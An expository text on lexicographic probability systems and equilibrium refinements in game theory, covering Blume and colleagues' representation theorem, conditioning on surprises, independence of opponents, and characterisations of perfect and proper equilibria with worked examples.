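Even if a game with ranked payoffs has equilibria, the usual methods of choosing between them may fail. Game theorists use refinements to exclude equilibria that depend on implausible behaviour. A sequential equilibrium, for example, requires players to have sensible plans even for parts of the game that they do not expect to reach, while perfect and proper equilibria have to withstand small mistakes. Quesada (2003), in *Negative results in the theory of games with lexicographic utilities*, shows that with lexicographic utilities:

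- Some games with moves in sequence have equilibria but no sequential or perfect ones.
- Some games in table form have equilibria but no proper ones, and no stable set of equilibria, which is another common refinement.
- Two games with moves in sequence can have the same table of strategies and payoffs but no sequential equilibrium in common.

A game with lexicographic payoffs can have a Nash equilibrium but no sequential equilibrium. Suppose the inspector can either stay at home and receive (2, 0) or go to the docks and play Fishburn's original game. There is a Nash equilibrium in which she stays at home, because nothing at the docks is worth as much to her, and the smuggler's plan makes no difference if she never goes. But a sequential equilibrium also requires the players' plans for the docks to be best replies to each other, and Fishburn's game has no such pair of plans.

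These failures arise when players rank their payoffs. *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* instead uses ranked beliefs to characterise perfect and proper equilibria.

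## Betting on a die that might land on its edge

A player with real-valued payoffs may still compare vectors if she ranks her beliefs in order of priority. Blume and colleagues developed this theory of choice in 1991 to solve a problem that ordinary expected utility theory has with events of probability zero.

### Events of probability zero

Suppose two tickets for the same roll of a die each pay $1 if it lands on an even number, and the second also pays $1 if it lands on an edge. The first ticket is weakly dominated, because it never pays more than the second and pays less if the die lands on an edge. But a bettor who assigns probability zero to that outcome expects $0.50 from either ticket, so she can choose the first and still maximize expected utility. That choice violates admissibility, the requirement not to choose a weakly dominated action.

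Her beliefs are also no help once the die has landed on an edge. To find the probability of a particular edge, given that the die landed on some edge, she would have to divide zero by zero. A player in a game has the same problem when an opponent does something she had ruled out. Backward induction requires a player to choose well at every point in a game tree, so she needs beliefs even at points she does not expect to reach.

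Both difficulties disappear if every event has a positive probability, but then no player can be certain of what another will do. When the players in the café game meet at B, for example, each is certain that the other will go there, which would be impossible if they had to give C a positive probability. Higashi and Hyogo (2008) note in *Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space* that a ban on events of probability zero would rule out equilibria in pure actions. We cannot delete the unlikely actions from the game either, because C is unlikely in one equilibrium and B in the other.

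Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, illustrate the conflict using two players, Ann and Bob. Bob will avoid certain actions if he is rational, so a single probability distribution cannot make Ann certain that he is rational and also assign positive probability to each of his actions. If Ann has an ordered list of distributions instead, the first can assign positive probability only to Bob's rational actions, and later ones can do so for the rest.

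### States, acts and axioms

The theory starts with a finite set of states. A die has 26, since it can land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. An act assigns to each state a lottery over consequences, so a bet on the die is an act. In a game, the states are the combinations of actions that the other players might choose, and each of a player's own actions is an act. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this framework in 1963. Its lotteries have known probabilities, which provide a scale for measuring both a person's utilities and her beliefs.

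To compare acts x and y given an event S, we make them identical outside S and ask which the decision maker prefers. Her answer doesn't depend on which consequences we use outside S. Suppose she preferred x to y with z outside S, but y to x with w outside S. By the independence axiom, an equal mixture of the two acts she preferred would be better than an equal mixture of the two she rejected. But both mixtures yield the same lottery in every state, so this is impossible. An event is Savage-null if she is indifferent between all acts given that event.

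Anscombe and Aumann's theory has five axioms. Three are familiar from lotteries: the person's ranking of acts is a weak order and satisfies the independence and Archimedean axioms. The other two are nontriviality, which means that she prefers some act to another, and state independence, which means that she ranks lotteries the same way given any state that is not Savage-null.

A person satisfies all five if and only if she maximises the expected value of one utility function under one probability distribution. Her Savage-null events are then exactly the events with probability zero.

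Blume and colleagues replace the Archimedean axiom with a conditional version that applies only to acts that differ in a single state. Let x pay $1 on face 1, y pay $1 on any edge, and z pay nothing. A bettor who considers edges possible but infinitely less likely than faces prefers x to y and y to z. The usual axiom requires some mixture of x and z to be worse than y, but she prefers even a one-in-a-million chance of x to y. The conditional axiom permits this because x and y differ in more than one state. It still requires her to make trade-offs within each state. If the prize on face 1 is $2, $1 or nothing, some chance of $2 must be better than $1 for certain, and some smaller chance must be worse.

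### The representation theorem

With this weaker axiom in place of the usual Archimedean one, the five axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function u and a lexicographic probability system (LPS), an ordered list of distributions p₁, ..., p_K, that represent the person's preferences. She ranks each act x by the vector

(Σ p₁(ω)u(x_ω), ..., Σ p_K(ω)u(x_ω)),

compared lexicographically. Each sum runs over all states ω, and u(x_ω) is the expected utility of the lottery that x yields in ω. The Savage-null events are those with probability zero at every level.

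The list never needs more levels than there are states. A bettor on the die would need all 26 levels if she thought each state infinitely more likely than the next. She would compare two acts by their utility in the most likely state, then in the second most likely, and so on. Blume and colleagues mention in their overview that David Kelsey studied a rule of this form for people who can rank states by likelihood but cannot give them probabilities.

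As usual, u is unique up to positive affine transformations. If the list is as short as possible, p₁ is unique too. We can replace a later distribution p_k with any probability distribution of the form

a₁p₁ + ... + a_kp_k, with a_k positive.

Suppose Ann's primary hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and her secondary hypothesis is that it lands heads with probability 3/4. Her preferences would be the same if her secondary hypothesis were that heads is certain, because twice the secondary distribution minus the primary one gives heads probability 1. If the only states are heads and tails, the direction of the suspected bias affects her choices but its size does not. When two bets have the same expected utility under the fair coin, one gives more utility on heads by exactly as much as the other gives more on tails, so any bias towards heads favours the first.

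The proof uses Hausner's theorem from the previous section. For simplicity, suppose no state is Savage-null.

1. Given any single state, her preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a utility function represents them. By state independence, the same function u works for every state.
2. Each act then becomes a list of utilities, one for each state. Her ranking of these lists is a weak order and satisfies the independence axiom.
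3. By Hausner's theorem, a lexicographic list of linear functions represents this ranking, with at most as many functions as there are states. Each function is a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states.
4. The weights in the first function cannot be negative, because then an improvement in some state would make an act worse. Dividing them by their total gives p₁. A later function may have a negative weight on a state, but only if an earlier function has a positive one. Adding enough of the earlier functions removes the negative weights without changing the ranking, and dividing by the total again gives a probability distribution.

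In their overview, Blume and colleagues sketch an argument about lotteries that also explains why the number of levels here is limited. The differences between better and worse acts form a convex cone, so some linear function is never negative on them. The differences on which this function is zero form a cone of lower dimension, for which we can find a second function. The dimension falls each time, so the process must end.

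Other axioms lead to the same kind of beliefs. *Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, De Cooman and Miranda, 2017) starts from the options a person would choose from each finite menu. It drops the Archimedean axiom and requires that an option she chooses remain acceptable when mixtures of the options on the menu are added to it. If comparisons between pairs of options determine all her choices, those choices meet the requirement exactly when a lexicographic probability represents them.

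Higashi and Hyogo infer the states themselves from a person's preferences between menus. They imagine someone who used to love peanut butter but is now allergic to it. She prefers a menu with an orange and peanut butter to one with the same orange alone, in case the allergy disappears. But she would give up the peanut butter for an orange with even a slightly higher chance of being sweet. Her primary hypothesis is that the allergy will continue, and she considers its disappearance infinitely less relevant.

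### The two bets

In Blume and colleagues' die example, the first distribution, p₁, gives each face probability 1/6, and the second, p₂, gives each edge probability 1/12. Both distributions give corners probability zero. Utility equals money. Bet x pays $v on face 1, and bet y pays $1 on face 2 or any edge.

At the first level, the expected payoff is v/6 for x and 1/6 for y. At the second level, it is 0 for x and 12 × 1/12 = 1 for y.

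| v | Bet x | Bet y | Preferred bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (0.1650, 0) | (0.1667, 1) | y |
| 1 | (0.1667, 0) | (0.1667, 1) | y |
| 1.01 | (0.1683, 0) | (0.1667, 1) | x |

If v is below 1, the bettor prefers y because of the faces alone. If v is exactly 1, x and y tie at the first level, and she prefers y because of the edges. If v is even slightly above 1, she prefers x, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

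Ordinary beliefs always give an indifference point here. If the die cannot land on an edge, the point is v = 1. If the total probability of landing on an edge is 0.001, each face has probability 0.1665, and she is indifferent when 0.1665v = 0.1665 + 0.001, or v ≈ 1.006. A smaller positive probability moves the point closer to 1 but still leaves it above 1.

The ranking of such bets can contain the waterworks ranking. A bet that pays an amount v on face 1 has the vector (v/6, 0), or (v/6, 1) if it also pays an extra $1 on every edge. The extra dollar plays the same role as praise did for the manager. If v can be any number from 0 to 1, no real-valued function represents the bettor's ranking.

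She would also refuse to give up one cent if the die lands on face 1 in exchange for a billion dollars if it lands on any edge. This preference is extreme. Someone who would accept the trade has ordinary beliefs that give an edge a small probability. The theory fits a player who lets an event like an edge landing influence her choice only when her main beliefs leave her options tied.

### Ranked beliefs and ranked payoffs

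Like the customs inspector, the bettor compares vectors. The bettor's vectors come from two beliefs and one utility function, whereas the inspector's came from one belief about the smuggler and two utility functions, one for weapons and one for cigarettes.

| | Ranked payoffs | Ranked beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for an act | (Σ p(ω)u₁(x_ω), Σ p(ω)u₂(x_ω)) | (Σ p₁(ω)u(x_ω), Σ p₂(ω)u(x_ω)) |
| What the second coordinate adds | A less important kind of payoff | States that are infinitely less likely |
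| Lotteries with known probabilities | May violate the Archimedean axiom | Satisfy the Archimedean axiom |

The last row distinguishes the bettor from the inspector. A lottery with known probabilities yields the same chances in every state, so it has the same expected utility under each of the bettor's distributions. The first coordinate therefore settles every comparison between such lotteries, and the bettor ranks them as an ordinary expected utility maximiser would. The inspector ranks a chance of weapons above the certainty of cigarettes even when the probabilities are known. Her preferences violate the conditional Archimedean axiom within a single state, so the 1991 theorem does not cover her.

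### Why the corners matter for admissibility

The bettor with two levels can still choose a weakly dominated ticket. Corners are Savage-null, so this bettor is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 on an even face or any corner and one that pays $1 only on an even face.

Blume and colleagues prevent this by extending state independence to all states. The bettor must then rank lotteries the same way given a corner as given a face. Since she is not indifferent between all lotteries given a face, she cannot be indifferent between them all given a corner, so no state is Savage-null. Every state then has positive probability at some level. In the die example, a third distribution p₃ can give each corner probability 1/8.

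Admissibility follows. Suppose x yields at least as much utility as y in every state and more in state ω. Then the expected utility of x is at least as high as that of y at every level, and strictly higher at the first level where ω has positive probability. So x is preferred to y, and the comparison is settled at that level or an earlier one.

Ordinary expected utility theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, which sounds similar to admissibility. It says that if a person likes x at least as much as y given each part of a partition of the states, and prefers x given some part, she prefers x overall. This does not rule out weakly dominated tickets. If edges are Savage-null, she is indifferent between $1 and nothing given an edge, so the principle does not require her to prefer a ticket with an extra prize on the edges. Admissibility does, because it compares the utilities of the prizes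 themselves.

Combining the stronger state-independence axiom with the usual Archimedean axiom gives a single distribution that assigns every state positive probability. The bettor must then trade off gains on faces against gains on corners. With an LPS, she can take corners into account without making this trade-off.

### After an unexpected event

To condition an LPS on an event S, we discard every distribution that gives S probability zero and condition the others in the usual way, keeping their order. With three levels for the die:

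- If the bettor learns that the die landed on an edge or a corner, she discards p₁. Her first belief is now that each edge has probability 1/12, and her second is that each corner has probability 1/8.
- If she learns that it landed on one of two particular edges, only p₂ remains, and each of the two edges has probability 1/2.
- If she learns that it landed on face 6 or an edge, her first belief is that it landed on face 6, and her second gives each edge probability 1/12.

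Blume and colleagues prove that the conditional LPS represents her preferences given S. When two acts are identical outside S, the terms for states outside S cancel at every level, so a distribution that gives S probability zero doesn't affect the comparison. At each remaining level, dividing the difference in expected utility by that level's probability of S gives the difference in conditional expected utility. At least one level always remains because no state is Savage-null.

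Evidence never changes the order of the levels, even if a later level gave that evidence a much higher probability. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives an example in which a coin can land on heads, tails, a normal part of its edge, a worn part, or one of two marked spots. The first level covers heads and tails. The second gives the normal edge probability 7/8 and the worn edge 1/8, and the third gives each marked spot 1/2. Someone who learns that the coin landed on either the worn edge or a marked spot becomes certain, at the first remaining level, that it was the worn edge, even though the second level gave what they learned a probability of only 1/8 and the third gave it probability 1.

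Dominiak and colleagues contrast this with Pietro Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model, in which a surprised person multiplies each hypothesis's initial weight by the probability it gave the event, then adopts the hypothesis with the highest score. If the second and third hypotheses have initial weights of 1/3 and 1/6, the second scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the third scores 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, so she adopts the third. An LPS rules out this comparison because it makes the third hypothesis infinitely less likely than the second.

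### Levels that overlap

On the die, the three levels cover different states. In general, the same state can have positive probability at several levels. Blume and colleagues give the example of a coin with these beliefs:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| p₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

They call an event S infinitely more likely than a separate event T if, whenever a person prefers act x to act y given S, she also prefers x to y given "S or T", whatever the two acts yield on T. In the coin example, heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but the combined event "heads or tails" is not.

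To see why, we can write each act as its utilities on heads, tails and the edge. The acts (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both have an expected utility of 1 under p₁. Under p₂, the first has 1 and the second has 1/2, so the first is better. If we raise the second act's utility on the edge from 0 to 2, its expected utility under p₂ becomes 3/2, which makes it better than (2, 0, 0) and reverses a preference that depended only on heads and tails.

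Blume and colleagues call an LPS whose levels share no states a lexicographic conditional probability system. They characterise it with an Archimedean axiom of intermediate strength. It requires the states to divide into groups, each infinitely more likely than the next, and the usual Archimedean axiom to hold within each group. Every distribution is then unique, not only the first. Each later distribution represents what the person would believe if she learned that no state at an earlier level had occurred.

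We can give the coin separate levels by splitting heads into two states, one where an honest toss lands heads and one where someone has rigged the toss. The first level then covers an honest heads and tails, and the second covers a rigged heads and the edge. But if nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so the theory can't derive separate probabilities for them from the person's choices.

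Dekel and colleagues see little reason to insist on separate levels. They argue that the intermediate axiom amounts only to the condition that the levels are separate, so it doesn't independently support requiring it. Ann's beliefs about the possibly biased coin are easy to understand, although both hypotheses include heads. They also show that beliefs with separate levels can overlap when we look at only part of a situation. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. Ann's first hypothesis is that each independently chooses A or B with equal probability. Her second is that one chooses A and the other C, with each arrangement equally likely. No pair of actions appears in both hypotheses, but if we consider only one player, the first hypothesis includes A and B and the second includes A and C, so they overlap at A.

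### Myerson's conditional systems

Roger Myerson had taken a different approach to surprises in 1986. His conditional probability system specifies a distribution p(·|S) for every non-empty event S, including events that have probability zero beforehand. Each distribution gives its own event probability 1, and they fit together by the rule

p(V|S) = p(V|T) × p(T|S)

whenever V is part of T and T is part of S.

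With finitely many states, a conditional probability system is equivalent to a lexicographic probability system (LPS) in which no state has positive probability at more than one level. To construct the LPS, let p₁ be the distribution given all states, p₂ the distribution given the states to which p₁ gives zero probability, and so on. To recover the probabilities given an event S, we take the first distribution that gives S positive probability and condition it on S. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, credits Peter Hammond with a careful proof of this equivalence, which Blume and colleagues had stated but not proved.

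People with these two kinds of beliefs can nevertheless make different choices. Suppose one bet on a coin pays $1 on heads or tails, and another pays the same but also pays a prize if the coin lands on its edge. In Myerson's theory, a person uses only her first distribution until something surprises her, so she is indifferent between the bets, however large the prize. She prefers the second bet only after learning that the coin landed on its edge, while someone with an LPS prefers it from the start. Myerson's theory therefore satisfies the usual Archimedean axiom but not admissibility.

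Dominiak and colleagues, who use a similar pair of bets, go too far when they say that an LPS rules out indifference between distinct acts. The die bettor is indifferent between $1 on face 1 and $1 on face 2, because the two bets tie at every level.

Some preferences can be represented only with overlapping levels. For example, Ann prefers $1 on heads to $1 on tails, but any larger prize on tails to $1 on heads. Halpern uses this two-state case to show that an LPS can express preferences that no conditional system can. Myerson's approach to conditional systems allows a person's attitude to risk to change after a surprise, while Blume and colleagues use one utility function throughout.

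### Two opponents who act independently

A player with two opponents often believes that they act independently. With a single probability distribution, we can define this in several equivalent ways, but with ranked beliefs the definitions come apart. Blume and colleagues compare three, from strongest to weakest:

- The probability of each combination of actions is the product of two separate probabilities, which may be infinitesimal.
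- The player's preferences between bets on one opponent's action do not depend on what the other opponent does.
- Only the first distribution in the LPS has to be a product.

The third condition allows obvious dependence at later levels. Suppose that in the first distribution, opponent 1 goes to café B and opponent 2 is equally likely to go to B or C. In the second, opponent 1 goes to C and opponent 2 goes to B. In the third, both go to C. The first distribution is a product, but if the player learns that opponent 1 went to C, she no longer thinks opponent 2 is equally likely to go to either café.

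Myerson found an example that meets the second condition but not the first. The following list of combinations, from most to least likely, does the same. Each opponent chooses A, B or C, the first letter is opponent 1's action, and each combination is infinitely more likely than the next:

AA, AB, BA, CA, AC, BB, BC, CB, CC.

Whatever one opponent does, A is the likeliest action for the other, followed by B and then C. Preferences between bets on one opponent therefore never depend on the other's action. But the probabilities cannot be products:

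1. AB comes before BA, so P₁(A)P₂(B) is infinitely larger than P₁(B)P₂(A).
2. BC comes before CB, so P₁(B)P₂(C) is infinitely larger than P₁(C)P₂(B).
3. Multiplying these relations and cancelling P₁(B)P₂(B) makes P₁(A)P₂(C) infinitely larger than P₁(C)P₂(A). AC would then have to come before CA, but the list has them the other way round.

The choice of definition matters because some equilibrium refinements, including perfect equilibrium, use the first condition. Blume and colleagues suggest that weaker refinements, based on weaker forms of independence, may also deserve study.

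We can also test for independence with ordinary probabilities. For three levels, take the mixture

(1 − r₁)p₁ + r₁[(1 − r₂)p₂ + r₂p₃],

with r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. For any finite set of acts, small enough values of r₁ and r₂ preserve all the strict preferences. *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* states that the first condition holds exactly when such mixtures are products for some sequence of values shrinking to zero. Halpern could prove this only by assuming that the number system with infinitesimals shares all the first-order properties of the real numbers. The same kind of mixture appears in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), where a designer uses an LPS about the participants' types to choose between mechanisms.

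Suppose each opponent independently goes to C by mistake with probability 0.01, and otherwise goes to B. The probabilities of zero, one and two mistakes are 0.9801, 0.0198 and 0.0001. The mixture has these weights when r₁ = 0.0199 and r₂ ≈ 0.005. Both r₁ and r₂ shrink as mistakes become less likely. The corresponding LPS has BB at the first level, BC and CB with probability 1/2 each at the second, and CC at the third.

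Govindan and Klumpp (2002), in *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs*, build independence into the beliefs by giving each opponent a separate LPS and then combining the lists. With levels numbered from 0, level k of the combined list is an equal mixture of all products whose level numbers add up to k. If each opponent's list is "B, then C", this gives the three levels above. The second level is not itself a product, because exactly one opponent makes a mistake in it, even though the mistakes are independent.

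The equal weights still allow one opponent to be far more prone to mistakes than the other. Govindan and Klumpp prove that any LPS that is independent in the strong sense is equivalent to one of these products. For example, suppose a mistake by opponent 2 is infinitely more likely than one by opponent 1. We can give opponent 1 the list "B, B, C" and opponent 2 the list "B, C, C". Level 0 of the combined list is then BB, and level 1 is an equal mixture of BB and BC. Level 2 gives BC probability 2/3 and CB probability 1/3, and CC first appears at level 3. Repeating an earlier level doesn't change the preferences, so this list is equivalent to BB, BC, CB, CC, which puts a mistake by opponent 2 ahead of one by opponent 1.

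## Ruling out weakly dominated strategies in a finite game

In the following game, both players receive 1 if they choose Up and Left, and 0 otherwise.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are Nash equilibria. At (Down, Right), a player who changes actions alone still gets 0. But Up weakly dominates Down, because it gives the row player the same payoff against Right and a higher payoff against Left. Similarly, Left weakly dominates Right. A row player who is certain of Right expects 0 from either action, so ordinary expected utility theory allows her to choose Down.

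Suppose she has an LPS whose first distribution assigns probability one to Right and whose second assigns probability one to Left. Up then yields (0, 1) and Down yields (0, 0), so she chooses Up. (Down, Right) is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though she still gives Left probability zero at the first level.

The players have finitely many actions, and one real number per profile is enough to describe each player's payoffs, so the vectors come entirely from her beliefs. A single distribution that gave Left a small probability δ would also make her choose Up, but it could make her choose wrongly if the payoffs changed slightly. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (Blume, 1986) shows this with a similar game. Suppose (Down, Right) pays both players ε instead of 0. With the LPS, she compares (0, 1) for Up with (ε, 0) for Down and chooses Down for every positive ε. With the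 single distribution, she compares δ for Up with (1 − δ)ε for Down. If δ is 0.01, she wrongly chooses Up for any positive ε below about 0.0101. Setting δ to 0 avoids this mistake but leaves her indifferent between Up and Down when ε is 0.

So a single distribution can rank her two actions in one game, but as with the bets on the die, no real-valued function can rank all acts as the LPS does.

### Lexicographic Nash equilibrium

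The 1991 paper *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* builds these beliefs into the definition of equilibrium. A lexicographic Nash equilibrium gives each player a mixed strategy and an LPS about the other players' actions, subject to two conditions:

- Each player's first distribution matches the strategies that the others use. If there are several opponents, it is the product of their mixed strategies.
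- If a player's first distribution gives positive probability to another player's action, that action is optimal for the other player under the other player's own LPS.

Neither condition restricts the later distributions, so the definition alone doesn't exclude any Nash equilibrium. For example, (Down, Right) meets both conditions if each player's LPS has only one level. Conversely, a strategy optimal under an LPS must be optimal under its first distribution, so the strategies in a lexicographic Nash equilibrium always form a Nash equilibrium. The definition becomes useful when we add conditions on the later distributions.

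Sequential equilibrium also combines strategies with beliefs, but a player turns to a later belief only after a surprise, as in Myerson's theory of conditional probabilities. If both players move once and simultaneously, neither can be surprised before choosing. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is therefore sequential, as van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, so (Down, Right) is sequential too.

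Blume argues that waiting for a surprise can also violate the sure-thing principle. A player may prefer one plan to another if a surprise occurs, be indifferent between them if it does not, and still choose the worse plan.

### Beliefs and vanishing mistakes

In 1975, Reinhard Selten ruled out equilibria like (Down, Right) without changing the theory of choice. He assumed that players occasionally make mistakes, so every action has some positive probability. A strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of profiles converges to it, where every profile in the sequence gives every action positive probability and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in that profile. If the column player means to choose Right but chooses Left with probability 1/n, the row player expects 1/n from Up and 0 from Down. Up is better for every n, so (Down, Right)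 is not perfect.

An LPS has full support if it gives every combination of the other players' actions positive probability at some level. *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* proves that, in a two-player game, a profile is a perfect equilibrium if and only if it is part of a lexicographic Nash equilibrium in which both players' beliefs have full support. Two levels are always enough. A player's first distribution can be the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and her second can be any of the opponent's strategies from Selten's sequence, because her own strategy is a best reply to both.

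In two-player games, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

We can turn an LPS into a sequence of mistakes by taking the mixtures from the previous section, such as (1 − r)p₁ + rp₂, and letting r shrink to zero. Once r is small enough, the mixtures preserve all the player's strict preferences between her actions.

We can also turn a sequence of mistakes into an LPS. Suppose the probabilities of an opponent's three actions are 1/2 + 1/n, 1/2 − 2/n and 1/n.

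1. As n grows, these approach (1/2, 1/2, 0), which becomes p₁.
2. From the original probabilities, we subtract the largest multiple of p₁ that leaves no negative numbers. The multiple is 1 − 4/n, and the remainder is (3/n, 0, 1/n).
3. Dividing the remainder by its total, 4/n, gives (3/4, 0, 1/4). This is the same for every n, so it becomes p₂ and the list is complete.

If the rescaled remainder still varied with n, we would take its limit as p₂ and repeat the subtraction. Each subtraction reduces the probability of at least one more action to zero, so there can be no more levels than actions. If a sequence does not converge, we can pick a subsequence that does, because there are finitely many actions.

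The LPS records the order of the mistakes but not how fast their probabilities shrink. In the example, the weight on p₂ is 4/n, but a weight of 4/n² would give the same LPS.

### Costly mistakes

Perfect equilibrium requires only that some sequence of mistakes supports the players' strategies. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed a stricter concept, proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are much less likely. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, presents Myerson's example, which adds a third action for each player, here called X and Y, to the game above.

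| | Left | Right | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **X** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

X is a poor action, which Down weakly dominates. But adding X and Y makes (Down, Right) a perfect equilibrium. Down is no longer weakly dominated, because it pays 2 more than Up against Y. Suppose the row player's three distributions are certain of Right, then Y, then Left. Her actions give these vectors:

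- Up gives (0, −9, 1).
- Down gives (0, −7, 0).
- X gives (−7, −7, −9).

Down is therefore best for the row player. The game is symmetric, so Right is best for a column player whose first distribution puts probability 1 on Down, whose second puts it on X, and whose third puts it on Up. Both players' beliefs have full support, so (Down, Right) is a perfect equilibrium.

These beliefs are strange. If the row player chooses Down, the column player loses nothing by choosing Left instead of Right but loses 7 by choosing Y. Yet the row player considers a mistaken Y infinitely more likely than a mistaken Left. Her beliefs could be less extreme, but she must consider a mistaken Y at least half as likely as a mistaken Left, or she would prefer Up.

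Proper equilibrium excludes such beliefs. In an ε-proper profile, every action has positive probability, and if one action is worse for a player than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε approaches zero.

A lexicographic probability system (LPS) respects preferences if, whenever an opponent prefers action a to action b, a first has positive probability at an earlier level than b. In a two-player game, a profile is a proper equilibrium if and only if it is part of a lexicographic Nash equilibrium in which both players' beliefs have full support and respect preferences.

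At (Down, Right), the column player's first distribution puts probability one on Down, so he prefers Left to Y whatever his later beliefs are. For the equilibrium to be proper, Left must therefore come before Y in the row player's LPS. But Up does better than Down at the level where Left first appears, so (Down, Right) is not proper. The only proper equilibrium is (Up, Left), with the row player's beliefs ordered "Left, Right, Y" and the column player's ordered "Up, Down, X".

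van Damme notes that adding even a strictly dominated action can create a new perfect equilibrium. In this game, changing the payoffs at (X, Y) to −10 would make X and Y strictly dominated, and (Down, Right) would still be perfect.

Respect for preferences is useful even without equilibrium. Asheim (2002), in *Proper rationalizability in lexicographic beliefs*, assumes only that players take every opposing strategy into account and respect each other's preferences, that everyone is certain of this, that everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. In almost all games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves, these assumptions lead to the backward induction outcome.

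Proper equilibrium can still give implausible results. In an example from van Damme, retold here with cafés, the row player can stay at home or go to café B or C. If she stays at home, she gets 2 and the column player gets 0. If they meet at B, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If they meet at C, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If she goes out and misses him, both get 0.

In one proper equilibrium, she stays at home and he plans to go to C. Given his plan, she would get 1 at C and 0 at B, so his LPS must put home at the first level, C at the second and B at the third. The second level makes C his best choice. But she could never get more than 1 at C, and she gets 2 at home, so if she goes out, it is more reasonable for him to infer that she hopes for 3 at B. He would then go to B, and she would have a reason to go out.

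*Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* proves that a proper equilibrium remains a lexicographic Nash equilibrium of the same kind if we remove a player's least preferred actions. Here we would remove B from her options. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens required more of a stable set of equilibria. If we remove an action that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in the set, the set must still contain a stable set of the remaining game. Removing C from her options leaves B as the only café she can visit, so he goes to B and the equilibrium fails.

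### Three or more players

With three players, two may disagree about what the third will do, and a player may believe that her opponents' mistakes are correlated. If we require only full support, lexicographic Nash equilibrium then gives all the Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Two of Blume's examples show that some of these equilibria are not perfect.

In the first example, player 1 chooses L, C or R, player 2 chooses T or B, and player 3 chooses l or r. The strategy profile (R, T, r) is an equilibrium in which no strategy is weakly dominated. The table shows how players 2 and 3 would fare if player 1 chose L or C by mistake.

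| | Player 1 chooses L | Player 1 chooses C | Player 1 chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2's gain from T over B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 3's gain from r over l, if player 2 chooses T | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Player 2 is willing to choose T only if L is at least as likely a mistake as C. Player 3 is willing to choose r only if C is at least 4/3 times as likely as L. Either condition can hold on its own, but both cannot hold if the two players share one belief about player 1, so the equilibrium is not perfect.

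The second example, which Blume takes from van Damme, depends on mistakes being correlated. Players 2 and 3 each have one action that always gives them a payoff of 1 and another that always gives them 0, so they choose the second only by mistake. Player 1 chooses between T and B, which give her the same payoff if neither of the others makes a mistake. T gives her 1 more if exactly one does, and B gives her 1 more if both do. If mistakes are independent and rare, one mistake is far more likely than two, so T is better. But she can choose B if she believes that two mistakes are at least as likely as one. The resulting equilibrium contains no weakly dominated strategy, but it isn't perfect.

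To characterise perfect equilibrium with any number of players, *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* therefore adds two conditions to full support. All players must derive their beliefs from one common LPS over complete strategy profiles, and that LPS must satisfy the strongest of the three definitions of independence in the previous section. If the beliefs also respect preferences, the result is proper equilibrium. The second definition of independence, which concerns preferences between bets, would not be enough, because one can use the list of nine combinations from the previous section to construct a game in which that definition admits an equilibrium that is not proper.

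Blume finds it hard to justify the assumption that players have the same later beliefs. Players may agree about what the others will normally do because they can work out each other's best replies, or because they have watched earlier rounds of the game. But later beliefs may concern irrational behaviour, which players can't work out by reasoning about best replies and don't observe in normal play.

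*Extended Proper Equilibrium* also compares the mistakes of different players. If a mistake would not lower a player's equilibrium payoff, all players must consider it more likely than any mistake that would lower the payoff of the player who makes it, whether that is the same player or another. In two-player games, this adds no restriction to proper equilibrium.

Another difficulty is that no finite procedure can verify strong independence for an LPS over complete profiles, as Callejas, Govindan and Pahl (2021) note in *A Finite Characterization of Perfect Equilibria*. Govindan and Klumpp's separate lists avoid this problem, because they can be tested for perfection with a finite number of levels that depends only on the number of players and actions. Two levels are enough for two players, but for three players with two actions each, a rough version of Callejas and colleagues' formula gives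 a bound of about 10⁷⁵ levels. They expect that better bounds exist.

But checking whether a given profile is perfect is NP-hard, even for three players who always receive the same payoff, as *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) proves. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

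Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium and a proper one. A game with ranked payoffs may have no equilibrium, as in Fishburn's example, but ranked beliefs do not cause this problem, because the players' payoffs are still real numbers and their later beliefs are part of the equilibrium.

1. Require every player to give each action a probability of at least ε. Payoffs are still real numbers and the remaining strategies still meet the conditions of Nash's proof, so the restricted game has an equilibrium.
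2. Let ε shrink to zero. Some sequence of these equilibria converges. An action with positive probability in the limit eventually has a probability above ε, so it must be a best reply along the sequence. The limit is therefore a perfect equilibrium.
3. Extract an LPS from the sequence by repeated subtraction, as above.

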